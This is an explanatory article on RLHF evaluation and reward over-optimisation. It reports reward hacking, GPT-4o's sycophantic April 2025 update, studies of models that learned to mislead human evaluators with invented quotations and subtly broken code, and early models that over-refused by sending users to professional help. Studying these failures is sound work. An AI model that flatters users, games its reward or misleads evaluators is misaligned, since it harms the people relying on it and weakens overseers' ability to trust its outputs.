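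This was visible in the project's early models, which told users to seek professional help at any hint of distress. Their harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores were still well inside it. Training had optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. Increasing the share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem.

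### What later tests confirmed

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter judge and asked how far a given number of comparisons can take a generator. Their answer is that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that developers allow. Divergence well beyond $\log M$ brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. The formula also implies steeply diminishing returns to data, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 40%.

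In the study's tests, the square root of $\log M$ explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak quality. $\log M$ itself did almost as well, and slightly better in two tests with noisy labels, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The study selected or reweighted existing replies instead of training a generator, and used no human labels.

The problem also occurs in methods that leave out the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's judgements. A quadratic in $d$, the best-of-n form, fitted about equally well, so the evidence for the rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for the curve's logarithmic form. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes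 the pattern as remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure in a released product involved sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Its responses flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

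OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The company trains its models on several rewards at once, and the update added one based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

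The checks before release missed the problem for different reasons:

- Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of those that decided the release measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and did not name sycophancy.

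OpenAI released the update because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a weak check on this change. OpenAI's user trials count thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks among their measures, so the trial partly measured the same thing as the new reward and shared its bias.

By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the instructions given to the model), and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since said it will treat personality and behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, add tests for sycophancy, and give more weight to hands-on testing. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

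OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that isolated the effect of each change. The reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is a plausible main cause, but how much it contributed is unknown.

### Do people reward agreement?

Human preferences in Anthropic's helpfulness data slightly favour replies that agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies from this data using 23 features, such as whether a reply was truthful or matched the user's beliefs. They then used the features to predict which reply people chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, but people also favoured truthful replies. A single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by at most about 6 percentage points.

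A preference of that size can still have a large effect after training. If agreeing with the user raises a reply's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, a Bradley-Terry reward model gives agreement a bonus of about 0.24. With a KL penalty of $\beta=0.1$, the exact solution multiplies the odds of agreeing by $e^{2.4}$, or about 11. A model that agreed with a mistaken user 10% of the time before training would then agree 55% of the time, if nothing else in the reward offset the bonus.

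In practice, other influences counteract the pressure toward sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues optimised replies against the reward model used for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. The replies were still less truthful than those the same reward model chose when the user's prompt explicitly asked for the truth.

Agreeing with the user is also often correct. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. Much of the gap came from cases where the user was right. When the user made a mistaken moral or interpersonal claim, however, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot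 Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

That contrast suggests that the bias depends heavily on who judges and what they think they are judging. A user rating a reply to their own question has a personal reason to like agreement. Studies cited in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) found that users rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality and were more willing to use them again. If the bias does depend on the judge in this way, users' thumbs-up clicks are a riskier source of reward than paid comparisons, which fits OpenAI's account.

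AI judges can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on scores from judges whose instructions stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. Its rate of inappropriate agreement was 3 percentage points higher than that of a model trained with matched instructions that played those values down. The team had picked values likely to have this effect. Randomly chosen values moved the results in both directions.

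### Five million votes on images

The Arena image study shows over-optimisation in a current image generator, and it used far more human data than most teams could collect. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter vision-language model to predict about five million votes cast on Arena, the public comparison site, on pictures from more than 100 generators. They then used *DiffusionNFT*'s algorithm to train FLUX.2 [dev], a 32-billion-parameter image generator, with that model as the reward model.

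When this reward model was the only reward, the score kept climbing while the pictures stopped improving and then got worse. At its best checkpoint, the trained model won 50.7% of comparisons with the untrained one, as judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash. The pictures stayed at least as attractive as before but left out more and more of the requested content. With PickScore as the only reward, the best win rate was 46.1%. Ban and colleagues blame the use of one overall score, which lets gains in beauty offset losses in accuracy.

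#### Checking the content

To fix this, they added rewards based on rubrics. For each of 10,000 training prompts, a language model wrote a list of about 18 yes-or-no questions in advance. During training, a vision-language model answered the questions for each picture, and the reward was the share answered yes. If a picture had no mandala, the question of whether the mandala was symmetrical automatically counted as a no.

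This reward alone had a win rate of only 36.6% because the pictures lost detail. Combined with the preference reward, it reached 58.9%, but the generator began adding objects that made the requested content easier to recognise. One prompt described children's toys that appeared only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, but the model also put a solid wooden horse on the table.

Ban and colleagues therefore added questions about what should be absent, such as unrequested objects. They applied these only to the prompts that a language model had classified as strict, about 31%, because a user who types a few evocative words may welcome additions. This raised the win rate to 64.2%. Applying the questions more widely gave 60.5% and tended to flatten the backgrounds.

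#### Vetoes

The team then examined 205 pictures that had lost to the untrained model's. Two faults recurred: garbled text that nobody had requested, and photorealism in pictures meant to be drawings or paintings. The team wrote a detector for each fault. The text detector examines one picture at a time, while the style detector compares each picture with the untrained model's picture for the same prompt, because excessive realism is hard to judge from a single picture.

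A detected fault cancels reward, but avoiding the fault earns none. If $z$ is the preference score relative to the batch average, and $v$ is 1 when a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise, the adjusted score is

$$\bar z=z-v\,\max(z,0)$$

The veto caps a faulty picture's score at 0, so a score of 1.2 drops to 0 and a score of −0.5 stays the same. When the team instead added the detectors' results to the reward, the win rate was 52.6%, compared with 63.5% for the veto. An added reward gives the generator a new target to optimize, whereas a veto only removes the reward for a known exploit.

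The vetoes did not improve the overall win rate, which was 64.2% without them. The model trained with vetoes won more comparisons for accuracy and clean text and fewer for composition. Averaging the weights of the models trained with and without vetoes gave the best result, 66.0%.

#### Results on the public leaderboard

The team then entered the models on Arena's leaderboard, where people vote blind. The starting model, FLUX.2 [dev], scored 1,133 points, the version without vetoes 1,190, and the averaged model 1,202. On the usual Elo scale, the averaged model's 69-point lead over the starting model corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons.

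Most of the gain, 57 points, came before the vetoes. The last 12 points are within the margin of error of about 13, so the leaderboard supports combining rewards much more strongly than vetoes. The voters also come from the same site as the reward model's training data, so the result may partly reflect the taste of that site's users. It is still much better evidence than a rising reward. The recipe without vetoes also raised another generator, Ideogram 4, from 1,204 to 1,224.

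Training the preference model on more votes raised the win rate, but slowly, as Aouad and colleagues' work would predict. Under the combined reward, the win rate rose from 53.7% with 10,000 votes to 60.7% with 100,000 and 64.2% with the full set.

### What the defences can and cannot do

Nearly every recipe includes a **KL penalty**, but the direct evidence that it helps is weak. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, quality depended only on the divergence the generator reached. A stronger penalty made training settle earlier on the same curve of quality against divergence, and it inflated the reward model's score more for a given quality. They caution that this could depend on the settings. Bai and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001, so a divergence of 100 lowered the reward by 0.1 points, and they thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

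A penalty also cannot prevent exploits close to the reference model. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of a legal-reasoning model, the reward rose between training steps 15 and 45 while accuracy fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL divergence stayed below 0.01. If that figure is a per-token average, as is common with GRPO, the divergence for a whole answer would be much larger, but a developer watching the logged KL would have seen nothing unusual.

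**Early stopping** worked about as well as a KL penalty in Gao and colleagues' tests and requires no extra computation. It depends on an independent measure of quality, and OpenAI's user trial was not one. Stopping when quality peaks avoids the later decline but does not raise the peak.

Developers can train several reward models, called an ensemble, and use their average or lowest score. Suppose three models give a strange reply 3.0, 0.5 and 0.4. Using the lowest score discards the first model's mistaken 3.0. But if all three give a padded reply about 2 because they learned the same bias from the same labels, using the lowest score doesn't correct the bias. Aouad and colleagues cite Coste and colleagues (2024), who found that ensembles reduced over-optimisation, and Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), who conclude in their paper's title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward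 hacking".

**Length control.** Subtracting reward for length blocks one common exploit, but the generator can still learn others. In tests on DPO-style methods, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that a length correction changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence but did not reduce over-optimisation, and might have made it worse. A length penalty is still worth using when the problem is padding.

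**Fresh comparisons.** New labels on the current generator's outputs address the main cause of the fall, because they cover the region the generator has moved into. The best evidence is still Bai and colleagues' controlled test of fresher data. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add $\beta d\log k$ to the final quality. With the sample coefficients above, two rounds would double the peak quality, from 1.48 to 2.96, and the peak would come at twice the distance. The calculation assumes that every round follows the same curve, which they did not test. Fresh labels cannot correct the labellers' own mistakes, so more feedback from the same ChatGPT users would probably have rewarded more flattery.

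**Combined rewards.** The Arena study provides the strongest evidence for combining rewards because people judged the final models. The content questions worked because they measured something the votes had missed, but they protect only the qualities someone has thought to check. In *Lens* (2026), a Microsoft team trained an image generator on rubrics alone, without a preference model. When the team left prompts about text out of the training set, the model averaged 0.832 on a test of rendered text, compared with 0.869 with the full set.

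Adding a reward can also lower quality. OpenAI's thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal probably did, and so did the Arena detectors when they were used as separate rewards. Developers should therefore test each new reward together with the others and have people review the highest-scoring outputs.

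## Judging the finished model

Training pushes the reward up whether or not the outputs improve, so developers need other evidence that RLHF worked. The most direct evidence is a blind comparison, in which people pick the better of two outputs, one from the trained model and one from the starting model, without knowing which is which.

### Designing the comparison

The starting model should be the version from just before RLHF, because a comparison with the pretrained model would also include the effect of SFT. Both models need the same sampling settings, and raters should see the two outputs in random order. The prompts should be new to both the generator and the reward model, and some should come from a different source than the training prompts. Some raters should be people who did not label the training data, like InstructGPT's second group of labellers, since a model can learn the particular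 tastes of those who did.

Suppose the trained model wins 55% of 400 comparisons. The 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.55\times0.45}{400}}\approx 0.049$$

or about 5 points, so the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50.1% to 59.9%. That is only just evidence of an improvement. Even if the true rate is 55%, a test of this size has roughly an even chance of giving a range that includes 50%. Getting a clear result 80% of the time takes about 780 comparisons.

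The formula also assumes that the votes are independent. If four raters judge each of 100 prompts, their votes on the same prompt will tend to agree. If the correlation between those votes is 0.3, the 400 votes carry about as much information as 210 independent ones, and the margin of error grows to 6.7 points. A fixed budget is therefore usually better spent on new prompts than on extra votes for old ones.

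### Public votes and AI judges

Public comparison sites supply both new prompts and new raters. On Arena, the version of FLUX.2 [dev] tuned by Ban and colleagues leads the untuned model by 69 points, with a margin of error of about 19 points if the errors in the two models' scores are independent. The tuned model would therefore win between 57% and 62% of direct comparisons. This is a clear improvement, although the team includes employees of the company that runs Arena.

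Public voters are weaker judges of accuracy. They are often anonymous and untrained, and may spend only about a minute on a comparison (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*).

AI judges cost far less than human judges, but they can distort the comparison between two models even when most of their verdicts look right. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-4's judgments with people's on summaries from an SFT model and an RLHF model. The table shows how often each model's summary beat a reference summary.

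| Judge | Reddit, SFT | Reddit, RLHF | News, SFT | News, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 40% | 40% | 8% | 24% |
| People | 40% | 48% | 30% | 30% |

GPT-4's judgments matched people's in 69% to 74% of individual cases. On news, though, GPT-4 gave the RLHF model three times the SFT model's win rate, while people saw no difference. Each figure comes from only 25 texts, so the human rates could be off by almost 20 points. Still, a developer who relied on GPT-4 alone would have reported a large gain that human judgments did not confirm.

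AI judges can favour whichever output comes first. They can also favour their own writing, as Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in a 2024 paper cited in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026). Developers can show the judge each pair in both orders and choose a judge unrelated to the generator and the reward model. They should also have people judge a sample of outputs from each model, and compare both the individual verdicts and the win rates with the AI judge's.

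### Unfamiliar prompts

Kirk and colleagues mainly studied how well RLHF generalises to new kinds of prompt. They built three summarisers from LLaMA 7B using Reddit posts: an SFT model, an RLHF model trained with PPO, and best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model. They tested all three on new Reddit posts and on news articles. For general instructions, they tested existing models of the same three kinds on two unfamiliar test sets. Each prompt in the harder set required several linked steps.

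With GPT-4 as the judge, RLHF beat SFT on every test set. On news, however, the performance of all three summarisers fell by about the same amount, so RLHF gave better summaries but was no less affected by the switch to news. On the multi-step instructions, RLHF's performance fell much less than SFT's. That is the study's best evidence that RLHF generalises, since people did not confirm its advantage on news, but this result also depends on GPT-4's judgments. Best-of-16 was better than RLHF at summarising but worse at following instructions.

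SFT can also generalise well if its data is broad enough. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), which concerns reinforcement learning in general, found that SFT on a carefully mixed dataset could generalise better than reinforcement learning with the same rollout budget.

### Variety of outputs

To measure variety, developers can sample several outputs for one prompt, turn each into a vector that represents its meaning, and average the distances between them. Kirk and colleagues did this with 16 summaries for each of 500 posts, and also counted distinct phrases. In parallel tests with the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model, the score for variety of meaning fell from 0.45 after SFT to 0.06 after RLHF, and the score for distinct phrases fell from 0.79 to 0.07.

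Given the same post repeatedly, the RLHF model wrote nearly the same summary each time. Its summaries of different posts were as varied as the SFT model's, though some other RLHF models lost a little variety there too. The team found no meaningful differences in early tests on instruction following, but their measures of variety suit short outputs better than long ones.

Kirk and colleagues tried KL penalty coefficients from 0.01 to 1 and found that higher values gave less varied outputs. This is odd, because the exact solution of the penalised objective approaches the SFT model as the penalty grows, and the SFT model's outputs are more varied. The result probably reflects how PPO behaved in these runs more than the objective itself.

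Newer models also lose variety, but RLHF is not always the cause. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models on 15 tasks after each training stage. The table shows how much of the base model's variety of meaning remained.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | 38% | 34% | 38% |
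| General assistant | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | 93% |

The reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards and no KL penalty, so the study does not test a reward model fitted to human preferences. It shows that SFT and DPO can remove most of the variety before reinforcement learning starts. The breadth of the SFT data probably matters a lot. The reasoning model learned from the outputs of only two other models. The assistant started from that narrowed model, but its SFT data came from more sources, and this stage typically recovered about 40% of the lost variety.

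Quality scores can hide a loss of variety. An AI judge chose the finished models' stories over the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, but the finished models' stories were 63% less varied in meaning. The reasoning model's wording became more varied, so a count of distinct phrases would have wrongly suggested that its stories had become more varied in meaning.

Some loss of variety is welcome, because part of the variety comes from wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct outputs, 83% of the drop in variety remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% on a programming test. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Shypula and colleagues in which preference-tuned models wrote a wider range of valid programs than SFT or base models, mainly because more of their programs were valid. Developers should therefore measure variety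 among good outputs as well as among all outputs.

Changes to the training method can recover some variety. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports average gains in variety of 18% and 14% over ordinary PPO for two small Llama models that summarised Reddit posts.

### Other side effects

Developers should rerun the benchmarks they used before RLHF, since the training can lower scores, as it did for InstructGPT on several benchmarks. To test for sycophancy, they can ask the same question with and without a mistaken opinion from the user. They should also check calibration. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes that pretrained models often assign accurate probabilities to their answers and that RLHF can make those probabilities less accurate. A well-calibrated model is right on about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80%.

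### Images, one skill at a time

An average score can hide what an image generator has learned. In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, Zhang and Liu (2026) compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium before and after training with Flow-GRPO. The reward came from GenEval's object detector rather than from human preferences, so the results concern correctness. They generated 32 images for each of 553 new prompts, using the same starting noise for both models.

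If $m$ of $n$ pictures are right, the estimated chance that a set of $k$ contains at least one right picture is

$$1-\binom{n-m}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

For example, if 8 of 32 pictures are right, a random set of four of them has a 70% chance of including at least one right picture. We can then work out how many pictures from the original model give the same chance of a right one as a single picture from the trained model.

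| Skill | One picture, before → after | Any of 32, before → after | Original pictures needed to match one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 84% → 98% | 100% → 100% | 4 |
| Two objects | 50% → 95% | 99% → 99% | 10 |
| Counting | 55% → 94% | 99% → 100% | 8 |
| Colours | 71% → 89% | 96% → 97% | 5 |
| Two objects with given colours | 37% → 79% | 90% → 98% | 8 |
| Spatial relations | 16% → 94% | 69% → 100% | More than 128 |
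| All prompts | 51% → 91% | 92% → 99% | 31 |

For the first four skills, the original model could already produce a correct picture for nearly every prompt, and training mostly made those pictures more common. But on 31 of the 100 spatial relations prompts, the original model failed all 32 attempts, while the trained model was right 93% of the time. The overall figure of 31 pictures doesn't describe any single skill.

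Test prompts should also include content that was not in the training set. In a separate run on spatial prompts, Zhang and Liu kept 20 kinds of object out of the training set. After 78,000 training pictures, the success rate rose from 17% to 53% for pairs of familiar objects, but only from 17% to 40% for unfamiliar ones.

Variety fell here too, with the average visual distance between pictures for the same prompt dropping from 0.36 to 0.24. The drop was largest for spatial relations, where the trained model tended to repeat one layout. A version trained without a KL penalty gave every picture the same pale background, but this did not affect the reward.

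The study's main weakness is that the same detector supplied the reward and judged the results, with no human check. The detector also makes mistakes. It rejected the original model's purple bears, which looked like toys, because it classed them as teddy bears. The main result is probably still sound, because Bhatnagar's study of another Flow-GRPO model, in which people checked the pictures, also found the clearest advantage on prompts that specified a position. A similar analysis of a model trained on human preferences would need separate human judgements of qualities such as anatomy, composition and style.

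### Errors that evaluators miss

Blind comparison assumes that people can tell a good output from one that merely looks good. Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, hired through Upwork, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

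| Task and training reward | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model for general chat | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, the two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved the models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often after RLHF, while correctness barely changed. On the reading task with the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than guessing when they judged the RLHF outputs. They spent at least as long on these outputs as on the earlier ones, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. The models had become better at inventing supporting quotations and keeping a bad argument consistent. Some of the faulty programs were harder to read and passed every test the evaluators wrote.

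*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a 2026 critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, disputes what caused this. They found that the training code cut the passages so short that roughly 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model did not receive the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text.

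They repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer Llama model, step-by-step reasoning and the full passages, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they made the same changes but kept the shortened passages, the model learned little, so access to the full passage made most of the difference. For the programming task, they found that the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not rerun that experiment.

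*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original team. They stand by their claim and say that many training systems shorten their inputs, and that withholding the passage imitates raters who have no time to check it.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so their work does not overturn its finding that people approved more of the wrong answers. But the experiment is weak evidence of how often well-built RLHF produces such answers, and better evidence of what can happen when a reward model cannot check the facts.

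Language can also mislead without being false. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

### Can AI help people judge?

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from comparisons, doubts that RLHF can keep up with more capable systems. In October 2026, he called it "extremely difficult to scale" and said it "will probably break down at some point", according to BetaKit. He expects large parts of AI development to become extremely hard for people to follow, so they will have to rely on AI to review other AI, which carries its own risks.

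The case for AI-assisted evaluation is that checking a suspected error is often easier than finding it. An AI assistant can write test cases, criticise an answer or split a long task into parts that a person can check. Two assistants can also debate the answer in front of a human judge.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of help works. In the Skywork-Reward-V2 tests, the best-equipped annotators improved the reward model most, but the tests did not measure the effect of the AI assistants separately from that of the other help. In the Arena image project, AI-checked questions about content helped produce pictures that public voters preferred. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports a benefit from debate when AI supplies the feedback, but it does not show that debate helps human judges.

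Wen and colleagues' results also suggest that better checking would help. When they trained models on whether answers were actually correct, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. However, they noted in 2024 that researchers had rarely tested assistance for human checkers on errors that look convincing. Automatic detection may not solve this problem either. Probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, had caught deliberately planted flaws almost perfectly in earlier work but did little better than chance on their RLHF model.

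AI assistance can therefore extend human judgement on some tasks, but nobody has shown that it will be enough to judge the systems Christiano has in mind. Developers can at least mix tasks with known answers into the final comparison, have some evaluators work alone and others with an assistant, and record how many wrong answers each group approves. If evaluators approve more wrong answers after RLHF, the model's win rate overstates its improvement.
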